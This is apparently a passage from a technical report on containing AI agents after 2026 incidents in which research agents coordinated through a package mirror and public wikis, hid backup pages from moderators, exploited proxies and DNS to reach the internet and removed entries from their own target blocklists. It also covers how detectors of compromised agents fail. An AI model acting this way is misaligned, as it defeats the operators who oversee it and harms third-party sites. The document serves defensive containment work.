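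OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily denied outbound network access to every workload in its research sandboxes. It blocked those workloads' access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from the environment.

Disabling the repositories would probably not have been enough, because METR found that agents had also left messages in another section of the cache and in labels attached to stored items. Removing the mirror closed all these places at once, including any the responders hadn't discovered.

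But the removal could not affect material stored elsewhere. Agents had kept credentials and attack tools in an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI had to clear separately, and had passed files to each other through datasets on Hugging Face. The removal also did not change how the models behaved. OpenAI reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

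### What a lasting cut requires

The first step is to remove agents' write access to any service they share, so that no agent can leave anything another agent can see, including directory names, labels and records of requests. The mirror can still supply packages if it offers a fixed, read-only copy.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. When the line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. An operator can therefore prevent some coordination by not advertising a channel, but this is no substitute for closing it, since OpenAI's agents found theirs without any such hint.

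Each agent also needs its own credentials. If agents share a login, the operator cannot tell from the account name which agent left a message, and cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all of them. But separate logins achieve little if the service allows some actions without a login. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login before agents built the directory board, which didn't require a login.

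Each run has to be isolated from earlier and later runs as well as from concurrent ones. Messages stay in a store after their author has stopped, so agents can cooperate without running at the same time. METR describes how the agent that founded the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed work involving hundreds of agents. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the research model had begun training in June with access to messages left by earlier models. A fresh store for each run, deleted when the run ends, would prevent both.

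The operator must then remove everything the agents have already stored, which can include keys, tools and copied files as well as notes, as the leftovers of 19 July show. An agent that has read a password may still hold it in working memory after it is deleted from the store, so the operator also has to end the runs that used the channel and replace every credential that appeared on it. Investigators will want a copy of the contents before the operator deletes anything, because METR needed one to count the participants.

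Finally, the cut has to reach every participant at once, because agents that keep their access can repost deleted messages or agree on a new meeting place. Something close to a simultaneous cut happened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped together for reasons METR could not establish. All 11 agents it had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon after, and activity fell sharply. But the next day, the remaining agents used a remote-code-execution flaw to take over the mirror and steal the key it used to sign administrators' credentials.

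Neither of OpenAI's interventions met all five requirements by itself:

| Requirement | Rebuild of 6 July | Shutdown from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| No shared write access | Not met, because agents could still create directories | Met for the mirror once OpenAI removed it |
| Separate credentials | Shared login withdrawn, but some actions needed no login | No longer needed for the mirror |
| Isolation between runs | Not met, because runs still shared the mirror | Met for the mirror |
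| Removal of stored messages | Met by accident | Met for the mirror, with outside copies to clear separately |
| Action on all participants at once | Met only while the mirror was offline | Evaluation stopped, but one related model ran until 29 July |

It is easiest to act on everyone at once at the store itself, where one rule can do the work of 1,200. These requirements suggest the following order:

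1. Block all access to the store and end the connections that are already open.
2. Copy the contents for investigators.
3. Stop every run that wrote to the store or read from it.
4. Revoke the credentials that agents used or posted.
5. Build an empty replacement and check that one test agent cannot see anything another leaves there.
6. Restart the work with new credentials.

Stopping 1,200 agents may take a while, and those still running could pass on a warning through the store unless the operator blocks it first. If the operator cannot tell which runs used the store, it is safer to stop them all.

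### When the meeting place is a public service

An operator cannot switch off somebody else's website the way it can switch off its own mirror. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in late July 2026, during its tests with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

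AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, although AISI had only 122 runs in the whole exercise. It needed GitHub's help to remove the agents' messages.

OpenAI's agents also used public sites. In late August, researchers discovered that agents had been communicating on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 self-chosen names, which may not match the number of agents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

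Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were apparently working on a test of web research, with supposedly controlled access to the web. Wikis are a natural source for such research, so a rule that permits reading the web will usually permit access to them. Because the traffic is encrypted, the operator cannot easily tell whether an agent is reading a page or editing it.

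If one site is blocked, the agents may simply communicate through another. Reuters later reported that researchers had found traces of the agents on at least 10 more sites, most of them obscure. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, and two were the personal websites of Polish technology workers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, put the number at 12 or more.

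Deleting the messages is difficult too, because a site's owner has to notice them and take the trouble to remove them. Nobody noticed the activity on DseWiki until late August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, the agents had also left backup pages, with names chosen to survive a moderator who deleted pages in alphabetical order.

For research tasks, the operator can replace the live web with a stored copy that agents can read but not change. The copy must not show agents what others have requested, or they could use their requests to communicate. It will lack anything published since the operator made it, and pages that respond to a search or a form won't work.

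The coding agent upgrading a library cannot work from a stored copy alone because it has to submit a pull request. The operator could let it write its changes to a private folder and have a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, check them and submit them to the code host. The agent then needs no write access to the code host, and its quarantine can block the site entirely. The check has to be able to reject changes, because a program that submits everything would also submit messages to other agents.

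### What isolation costs, and a supervised alternative

Complete isolation duplicates work. If 1,200 agents each have a private package mirror, they may download the same package 1,200 times. A shared read-only copy avoids this, but it contains only the packages that somebody chose in advance, so an agent that needs another package has to wait for a person to add it.

Cutting a shared channel does more harm to systems that depend on cooperation. Companies divide big programming jobs among agents that have to know what the others have changed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the Hugging Face attack as both a security incident and days of sustained, coordinated work. It examines what similar agents would do with a problem worth solving, and reports that cooperating agents succeeded where the research team's earlier tools had not.

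OpenAI thinks communication between agents is not inherently a problem but can create risk. It trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, in which an agent hands parts of its task to a few others and exchanges information with them. By OpenAI's account, the problem in July was that agents with different tasks found their own way to collaborate outside those limits.

An operator can build a supervised channel by routing all messages through a relay that it runs and that admits only agents assigned to the same task. The relay attaches each sender's verified identity, keeps a log that agents cannot edit, limits how much each agent may post, and hides all messages from the agents when the task ends. The operator can read the messages without intercepting encrypted traffic because each agent's connection ends at the relay. It can quarantine one agent by revoking that agent's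 access to the relay, or all of them by turning the relay off.

The relay also has to limit what a message can authorise. In the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead. Some agents refused to join, and one said so on the board, but OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. A relay can label each message as coming from another agent, and the operator can require approvals to come from a person or a separate system. Whether the receiving agent respects the label depends on its training, which OpenAI is now trying to improve.

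Supervising a large group of agents is expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days to analyse the board and the transcripts. Its investigators often needed a lot of context to understand a message, and the AI agents helping them tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Someone judging messages as they arrive would have less time and context. Smaller groups are easier to supervise, since ten agents on one task produce far fewer messages than 1,200 on hundreds of tasks.

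Giving agents a supervised channel may also encourage them to create unsupervised ones. OpenAI believes that its models began improvising message boards because training with the official tool had taught them that working with other agents is useful. An operator who provides a relay therefore still has to keep agents from writing to the package mirror, the cache and any other store they share.

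## The limits of containment by proxy

In July 2026, the agents also used the package mirror that carried their messages to reach the internet. OpenAI had installed the mirror so that its sandboxes would not have to contact public package registries. Whether agents can reach the internet through such a safeguard depends on how it handles requests.

### Relaying and fetching

A relaying proxy, such as the exit in the coding agent's policy, forwards an encrypted session without decrypting it. The agent's software still checks the server's certificate, and the proxy has to interpret only the opening message.

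A fetching proxy downloads material on the agent's behalf. When the agent requests a package from a mirror, the TLS session ends at the mirror, because that is the server the agent meant to contact. The mirror can therefore read the request. If it has no copy of the package, it opens its own session to a public registry, downloads the package, stores it and sends it to the agent. It contacts the registry from its own address, with its own network permissions and sometimes its own credentials.

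OpenAI's sandboxes used two services of this kind. Artifactory supplied packages, and WebCache, which was available to some workloads, retrieved web pages under central controls.

A fetching proxy can log every package an agent requests without anyone intercepting a session, which suits an operator who does not want to decrypt traffic. However, the agent can no longer check the registry's certificate, so it has to trust the proxy's copy unless the publisher provides a signature or checksum. More seriously, the proxy has to interpret detailed requests from an agent that may be hostile, and a mistake can produce a connection the operator never meant to permit. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has rights that its caller lacks and the caller can trick it into using them.

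### Transitive reach

An agent's transitive reach is everything it can affect through the systems it may contact, as well as those systems themselves. An operator can work it out by drawing a graph, with an arrow from X to Y wherever X can open a connection to Y. The coding agent's graph has these arrows:

- agent → model API
- agent → code host
- agent → package mirror
- package mirror → three public registries

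Let D(x) be the set of systems that x can contact directly. D(agent) has three members, and a firewall can list them. As long as the mirror works as designed, the agent can get packages from the registries but cannot otherwise affect them. If the agent can make the mirror fetch any address, its reach grows to

D(agent) ∪ D(mirror)

which combines the two sets. The same step applies to any further system the agent can manipulate, so in the worst case it can reach every system that a chain of arrows connects to it.

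With a mirror limited to three registries, the combined set has six members. The hijacked agent still cannot send its credentials to the outside server named in the hostile issue, because no arrow leads there. If the mirror has open internet access, the agent can reach that server and every other public server through it. The agent's firewall rules are identical in both cases, so an auditor who read only those rules could not tell the two cases apart.

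Something outside the mirror, such as a separate firewall between it and the internet, has to enforce the limit to three registries. The mirror's settings may name the registries it should use, but a flaw that makes it fetch an arbitrary address can bypass those settings. The firewall would still block addresses outside the three registries.

| What the mirror can contact | Mirror works as designed | Agent can make it fetch any address | Agent controls the mirror |
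|---|---|---|---|
| Three registries | Packages from those registries | Any page on the registries' servers | The same pages, plus attempts to upload |
| The open internet | Packages from the configured registries | Any public website | Any public server |
| Nothing, because the operator filled it in advance | Stored packages | Nothing outside | Nothing outside |

Uploads matter because public registries accept packages from anyone with an account, which is how one of Anthropic's models published malware on PyPI. Encryption hides uploads from the firewall, but PyPI receives them at a separate hostname, so an operator can block them by leaving that hostname off the mirror's allowlist. In every row of the table, an agent that controls the mirror can also tamper with packages that other agents install.

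The graph should also include the company's internal systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents made the mirror send a request to its own internal interface on 12 June, about two weeks after they first used it to reach the internet. Such interfaces often accept any request from the same machine, so the operator has to block the mirror's fetching function from contacting them.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and recommends reviewing these chains of access instead of checking each tool separately. Raftari points out that Artifactory was simultaneously a package proxy, a target for agents seeking more privileges and a shared memory. A review of any one of those roles could have missed the danger of combining them.

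### How the guarantee fails

OpenAI's incident shows that a flaw in the proxy can let an agent escape. On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. Those controls made an exception for the mirror, and the agent then got out by exploiting it. OpenAI had blocked the mirror's known weaknesses when it rebuilt it three days earlier, but the agents found another. Limiting the mirror's own connections would have helped against both the known flaws and the unknown one.

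Some permitted services will contact other sites on a user's behalf. On 26 May, agents with access to WebCache used an exposed credential to set up a small proxy application on Hugging Face's hosting service. Within five minutes they were sending a web search through it, and 15 minutes later they used it to set up another proxy. In July, agents also had a public screenshot service open pages for them and return the results as images. Any service that runs customers' code or opens web addresses on request may be able to reach the whole internet, so allowing it can give agents access to sites that the allowlist would otherwise block.

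Limiting an agent to read-only requests doesn't solve this. Alderson's *ai safety vs security* criticises OpenAI for assuming that agents could not write to the internet if a proxy blocked POST, the method web clients normally use to submit data. Requesting a page can trigger actions on some services, and the requested address can carry information. Data can also leave through a service run by the operator's own supplier. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way to take data out through the file-storage part of its own API, which its sandbox had to be able to reach.

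Credentials can extend an agent's reach without any change to the network, as the shared login for OpenAI's mirror did. A mirror may also hold a key to a private repository that none of the agents should read. The fixed exit addresses described earlier can make this worse, because a service that allows requests from the mirror's address will also accept those that an agent tricks the mirror into sending.

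The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI's rule is that delegated authority must narrow at each step in a chain of systems. A mirror that follows this rule would use a read-only credential for each agent's request, even if the mirror itself could do more. The rule cannot cover credentials that agents find or guess. Raftari recounts a May 2026 evaluation in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations, using publicly exposed credentials in two cases and a guessed password in the other.

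Even a perfect proxy cannot contain an agent that has another network path out. In September, an OpenAI research agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. An administrative network, a machine with two network connections or a private link to a cloud provider can also give an agent a way around the proxy.

The last failure is a boundary that the workload can change. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes an agent whose code included a list of machines it must not target. The agent found the file and removed an address so that it could target that machine, and only the controls outside its virtual machine stopped it. Alderson describes a subtler case at OpenAI, in which a sandbox permitted any server name within Microsoft's cloud-storage domain without checking where the name led. The agents could not change this allowlist, but it relied on name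 records on their own machine, which they edited so that an invented name in that domain pointed wherever they liked.

| Failure | Main remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the proxy | Use a separate firewall to limit the proxy's own connections | Misuse of the destinations still permitted |
| Permitted service that relays for others | Replace it with a stored copy filled in advance | Tasks that need current material |
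| Shared credentials | Give each agent its own read-only credential | Credentials the agent finds elsewhere |
| Second network path | Add an independent firewall that refuses anything unlisted | Links that bypass that firewall |
| Workload that can change its boundary | Enforce the policy on a machine the agent cannot control | Flaws in the barrier around that machine |

A prefilled mirror removes more network paths than the other remedies. A job outside the sandboxes downloads the packages, checks them and writes them to the store, and the mirror serves them without making any outbound connection. However, the store falls behind on security fixes unless the operator refills it regularly.

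Prefilling also allows a truly read-only mirror. A mirror that fetches packages on demand adds to its cache whenever an agent requests something new, so agents can change its contents even without write permission. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends separating authority to read from authority to write, and controlling every path by which an agent can leave something lasting. An ordinary download from an on-demand mirror can be such a path.

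### Testing whether two layers are independent

Two layers are independent if no single fault can disable both. Layers that run the same software, such as two copies of one proxy placed in a row, share every undiscovered flaw in it. Layers might also share a fault because they accept the same administrator's password, load the same configuration file or make an exception for the same service.

If two layers each miss 1 per cent of attempts and their failures are unrelated, an attempt gets past both 0.01 per cent of the time. If half of each layer's failures come from a fault they share, the figure is slightly over 0.5 per cent, about 50 times as high.

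In practice the odds are worse than either figure, because an agent can learn from each attempt. Attackers facing several independent controls can often circumvent them in sequence, not simultaneously as OpenAI says they must. The agent did this on 9 July when it took over the virtual machine and then turned to the mirror. An extra layer is worth much more if a breach of the previous one sets off an alarm and somebody responds before the agent gets through the next.

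GitHub's firewall for agents has two layers of defense against an agent that bypasses the Squid proxy, but only one against an agent that takes control of the proxy, because the host rules let Squid connect anywhere.

An operator can test each layer in a copy of the environment by switching off the other layer and trying to send data to an outside server. Each layer should block the attempt alone. Tests run only from the sandbox can't show whether the proxy has open internet access, so the operator should also run them from the proxy, with administrator rights, since an agent that exploits the proxy may gain those rights.

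### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's redesign, published in August 2026, assumes that an agent may compromise any single workload, service or machine. The company is restricting its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, and it now counts shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links as possible ways out. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. Their code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. Further controls prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary.

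OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reviewed workloads individually before letting them resume. OpenAI now checks even approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volume. Monitoring models' behaviour adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

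These changes address all the failures in the table above, but one service could still pose a risk. High-risk workloads are still allowed to use what OpenAI describes as a cached internet-access service, and other research workloads can use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves. If both groups share one copy of the service, that copy needs an internet connection, and a flaw in it could give a high-risk workload the access that the policy forbids. Separate copies would prevent this, provided the one for high-risk workloads had no outbound connection.

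The DNS incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query on 20 September, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The agent got through a gap in the sandbox's filter. A separate layer across the cluster should have covered that gap, but it either was not yet working there or had the same gap. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

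Anthropic was responding to a different failure, in which its models had used internet access that somebody left open by mistake. It blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default, retired shared internal services, required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. It moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity evaluations to stronger sandboxes and is having unreleased models try to escape from the virtualisation software. It also automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, which is especially important for coding agents because an agent that can edit the files defining a firewall can propose more network access for itself.

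The file-storage problem shows that the model's API, the only destination Anthropic's evaluations may contact by default, also needs limits. A component that adds the API key from outside the environment could accept requests for model responses and refuse the rest, but it would have to read the requests.

Anthropic also built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company searched its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its standard sandbox, although models had used configuration errors.

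Alderson objects to relying on measures like the classifier because detecting an escape is different from preventing one. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew how agents were using the mirror, but the evaluation continued, whereas a firewall rule doesn't depend on anybody deciding to act. Outsiders have little evidence on how well OpenAI's new controls work. Alderson points out that METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and repairs.

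### Containing an experimental computer worm

Guan and colleagues had to solve a similar problem before studying a computer worm driven by a language model. In 15 seven-day trials, they released the worm into a closed network of 33 virtual machines. It gained administrator rights on an average of 23 machines, so the researchers could not trust any safeguard inside the virtual machines. They placed every control that had to withstand the worm on the underlying host machines or on supporting servers.

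They used four layers:

1. A firewall on each host refused all traffic leaving the virtual machines except on a short list of permitted routes. Machines in the same trial could contact one another and a few essential services, and web requests went to a proxy. The firewall dropped everything else, including all IPv6 traffic.
2. The proxy answered web requests from a store that the researchers had filled beforehand. If the store lacked an item, the proxy returned an ordinary error.
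3. Rules on the laboratory's own servers blocked their connections to the internet, so neither the proxy nor the DNS resolver could carry a request outside.
4. The worm needed a permit from a service on the host before it would start. This guarded against someone launching it elsewhere by accident, but not against a malicious person, who could delete the check from its code.

Unlike the relaying exit, this proxy terminated TLS, using a certificate authority that the researchers had installed on every virtual machine. They overlooked containers, which keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so software in a container did not trust the proxy.

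Only the host firewall can stop traffic that does not use the web, and it deliberately lets web traffic through to the proxy. Guan and colleagues therefore give the proxy's machine two protections that they describe as independent. A local server answers the proxy's outgoing TLS connections so that no handshake leaves the machine, and a firewall rule drops any outbound packet that gets past the server. A fault in either protection leaves the other working, but the local server receives those connections only because another rule in the same firewall sends them there. A mistake that cleared all the firewall's rules, or an intruder who controlled the machine, would disable both protections.

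The team expected mistakes of this kind. One program continuously checked the containment rules, and the permit service refused new launches if any rule was missing. Another program checked every 60 seconds that web traffic was still going to the proxy and restored the route if necessary. A review after the experiments still found a weakness in one firewall rule. The rule identified packets by their source address, so a program with administrator rights could have faked the address and sent one-way packets to a few services on the host. It could not have opened a TCP connection, because the replies would have gone elsewhere. The fix is to check which network interface a packet arrives on, because the sender cannot fake that.

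The researchers saw no breach of containment, which is encouraging evidence for a prefilled proxy behind an outside firewall. But the worm ran on an open model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. The worm showed skill at attacking applications and operating systems, but not the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart from their host.

### The dispute over sandboxing

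A stronger model may get past the hypervisor. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded from a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled in hacking. The tester had expected GPT-5.6-Cyber to succeed, and wrote that the "frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". Even features that seem harmless, such as a display, gave the model more to attack.

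If the firewall runs on the same host as the agent's virtual machine, an agent that escapes onto the host may be able to switch it off. A firewall on a separate machine would still stand between the agent and the internet.

*AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. In a passage quoted by Willison from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions in a package cache, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that replacing the cache with email, Slack and shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal agents, would produce "the two halves of a worm". One half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other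 is an agent that passes the message on.

Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown models will spread such messages, although nobody has found one in the wild. His argument does not depend on any agent escaping. An agent that answers email has an arrow to everyone it may write to, and if their agents read the messages, more arrows lead from those agents to others. A firewall can remove the first agent's email arrows only by stopping it from sending email.

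Alderson gives the strongest reply. He argues that the sandboxes failed because they were poorly designed, so their failure proves little about sandboxing in general. He says every security professional he knows would have rejected OpenAI's arrangement in review. In his view, AI companies have grown used to safeguards that usually work, but a security fix has to work every time. He cites a benchmark in which attackers with 15 attempts got Anthropic's Opus 5 to follow injected instructions 2 per cent of the time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed about half the time.

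Other security specialists agree that the barriers were weak. In *'Really embarrassing'*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that Dominic White of Orange Cyberdefense blames the Hugging Face breach on basic flaws rather than the AI's brilliance. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable hacking tools could have escaped in the same way, and that this surprises people only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. In the worm study, which offers a rough check on this claim, Guan and colleagues gave an open model from 2025 its own hacking tools and a total of 15 weeks of running time, and their more careful containment held.

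Alderson wants cybersecurity evaluations to run with no internet access at all, and he complains that neither company has committed to this. Both are closer to it than he allows, since Anthropic's August guidance makes it the default, with exceptions for evaluations that need the internet, and OpenAI now denies high-risk workloads even transitive access. His criticism of the original design is convincing. Although the flaw that let the agents out in July was unknown at the time, a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the mirror failed.

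James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali go further and propose Guillotine, a hypervisor that treats a powerful model as a potential adversary (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The hypervisor would have no network connection, enforce isolation in hardware and include fail-safes like those in a nuclear plant.

These measures suit evaluations, which can often run without the internet, but they do not address Green's worry about agents whose work is communicating. Companies are also giving agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive.

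The coding agent falls between the two cases. It can get its packages from a prefilled mirror, and a separate program can submit its work, leaving it no direct route to the public internet. But someone still has to read the pull request, and if that reader is another company's agent, a hostile instruction in the text can pass from one well-built sandbox to the next.

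## What encrypted traffic hides and what reading the content would add

An operator who leaves traffic encrypted cannot read a hostile instruction in a pull request, but may still be able to tell from metadata that the agent is misbehaving. The clearest sign is a new destination. The coding agent upgrading a library needs only three servers, so an attempt to reach a fourth is worth investigating, and the exit's log already records it. Some of these attempts are false alarms, such as when an uncompromised agent follows a link in a package's documentation.

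Unusual volume is easier to misread. During a library upgrade, 50 MB uploaded to the code host would stand out, but 50 MB uploaded to the model API might only be one long conversation re-sent a hundred times.

Regular polling can expose a program that is checking for an attacker's instructions. If the firewall blocks incoming connections, an outsider cannot connect to the agent, so hostile code has to check for instructions repeatedly. A request every 60 seconds looks different from the irregular bursts of traffic from a working coding agent, although an uncompromised agent also polls while it waits for a build to finish.

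When many agents with unrelated tasks start contacting one host, they may be using it as a meeting place. OpenAI's research agents returned for weeks to an obscure German wiki. Simply counting the agents that contacted each host might have drawn attention to it. The same count would not have revealed the message board in OpenAI's package mirror, because every agent had a legitimate reason to contact the mirror.

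A proxy can log each request an agent makes, so the operator can match outside calls to the user's instructions. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, has published a design that does this with the web server NGINX and the tracing tool OpenTelemetry. According to the design, the log captures network behaviour but not intent.

The server's name is very important in a log of encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, comparing them with "behavioural twins", the same programs talking to services unrelated to AI. Two rules that looked only at processes and connections wrongly flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, though the test covered only 12 synthetic agents on one workstation.

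That detector lost track of providers behind shared content delivery networks once the computer's cached DNS record expired, after one to five minutes. It also detected an intermittently active agent in only about one in three scans. A network exit that logs the server's name as each connection opens avoids both problems, unless the client encrypts the name.

### How well classifiers read encrypted traffic

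A classifier can learn patterns too subtle for a written rule. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues divided agents' encrypted traffic into short time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. An agent that generates an image, for instance, sends a description, pauses, then transfers a large file. Their neural network distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 per cent accuracy and 50 individual agents with 86.7 per cent.

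Traffic to the model can by itself reveal what kind of task agents are working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task. Their classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, it still reached 78 per cent for teams with a central planner and 66.5 per cent for teams whose members all talked to one another.

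Those results depend on conditions resembling the ones the classifier was trained on. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one way of organising a team of agents and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. An operator who reorganises a team may therefore have to collect new data and retrain the classifier.

Recognising an agent's task is also easier than recognising misuse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested whether misuse could be recognised in 3,114 recorded runs of coding agents. Three of their 20 tasks were malicious: writing attack code, trying to get out of a restricted sandbox, and attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. They trained 13 existing classifiers on packet sizes, directions and timing, with the addresses hidden.

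All 13 classifiers scored above 90 per cent accuracy, but one that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4 per cent, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. Seven detected fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better ones, detected 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs.

Four of the classifiers caught nearly every attack on the website, because scanning and repeated probing produce distinctive traffic. They caught none of the attempts to write attack code or escape the sandbox, which look like ordinary programming from outside. An operator would have one advantage over the classifiers, knowing the destinations that Li and colleagues hid. However, the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks, and a real compromise may resemble none of them.

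### Ten compromised agents among 10,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when compromise is rare. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents, of which 10 are compromised, and the detector flags 95 per cent of compromised agents and 1 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 compromised agents and about 100 honest ones.

The share of flags that are correct is the detector's precision. If π is the fraction of agents that are compromised, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

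precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With these numbers the precision is 8.7 per cent. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would hardly change it, whereas a lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | Honest agents flagged | Compromised agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

At the error rates it had in the ANT test, Deep Fingerprinting would raise about 114 flags, eight or nine of them correct. False alarms also accumulate over time. If a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate runs daily and its errors are independent from day to day, it will flag about a quarter of the honest agents at least once in a month.

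Few evaluations test for this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test samples. They then tested their own detectors, which read records of an agent's tool calls. These records reveal far more than encrypted traffic does. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct, which is about 12 false alerts for every true one. Detectors they trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another.

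Classifiers seem to overcome the problem for an eavesdropper satisfied with one target conversation in five, but an alarm that misses four out of five compromised agents would serve an operator poorly. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out questions about money laundering from the encrypted replies of 28 language models, then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each target. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 per cent when the classifiers had to find only a fifth of the target conversations. When they had to find half, precision for nine of those 17 models fell to between 0.2 and 10.5 per cent.

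The projection also rests on limited data. If a test of n harmless cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. McDonald and Bar Or had 11,716 background questions, so even no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of one in 3,900. At that rate, a classifier that finds a fifth of the targets would have a precision of about 7 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. To establish the 0.01 per cent rate in the last row of the table, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

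### Escalating from a weak alarm

Cutting off all 109 flagged agents would interrupt about 100 honest ones, and engineers who lose work to false alarms will soon want the detector turned off. It makes more sense to start with measures that let honest agents keep working and that the operator can easily undo, while gathering better evidence.

If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will flag about nine of the compromised agents in the group of 109 and only one honest agent. This raises precision from 8.7 to 90 per cent. But two classifiers that read the same packets will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence.

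A decoy is a good candidate for a second check on agents that another detector has flagged. *AgentShield* (2026) gives agents fake tools that no legitimate task requires, and also checks the parameters of their tool calls. On commercial models, it detected between 90.7 and 100 per cent of successful attacks and raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. By the 3/n rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. At that rate, it might raise 60 false alarms if used on 10,000 honest agents, but fewer than one if used only on the 100 already flagged. On the network, the operator can plant the name of a server that no task needs and watch for attempts to reach it.

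The response can then follow the evidence:

1. After one weak alarm, keep more detailed logs and tighten the agent's bandwidth cap.
2. If the pattern continues, remove the destinations that the agent can do without and hold its other new connections for a verdict.
3. After a second, independent sign, refuse everything except the model API.
4. Once investigators confirm the compromise, end the run and replace every credential the agent could read.

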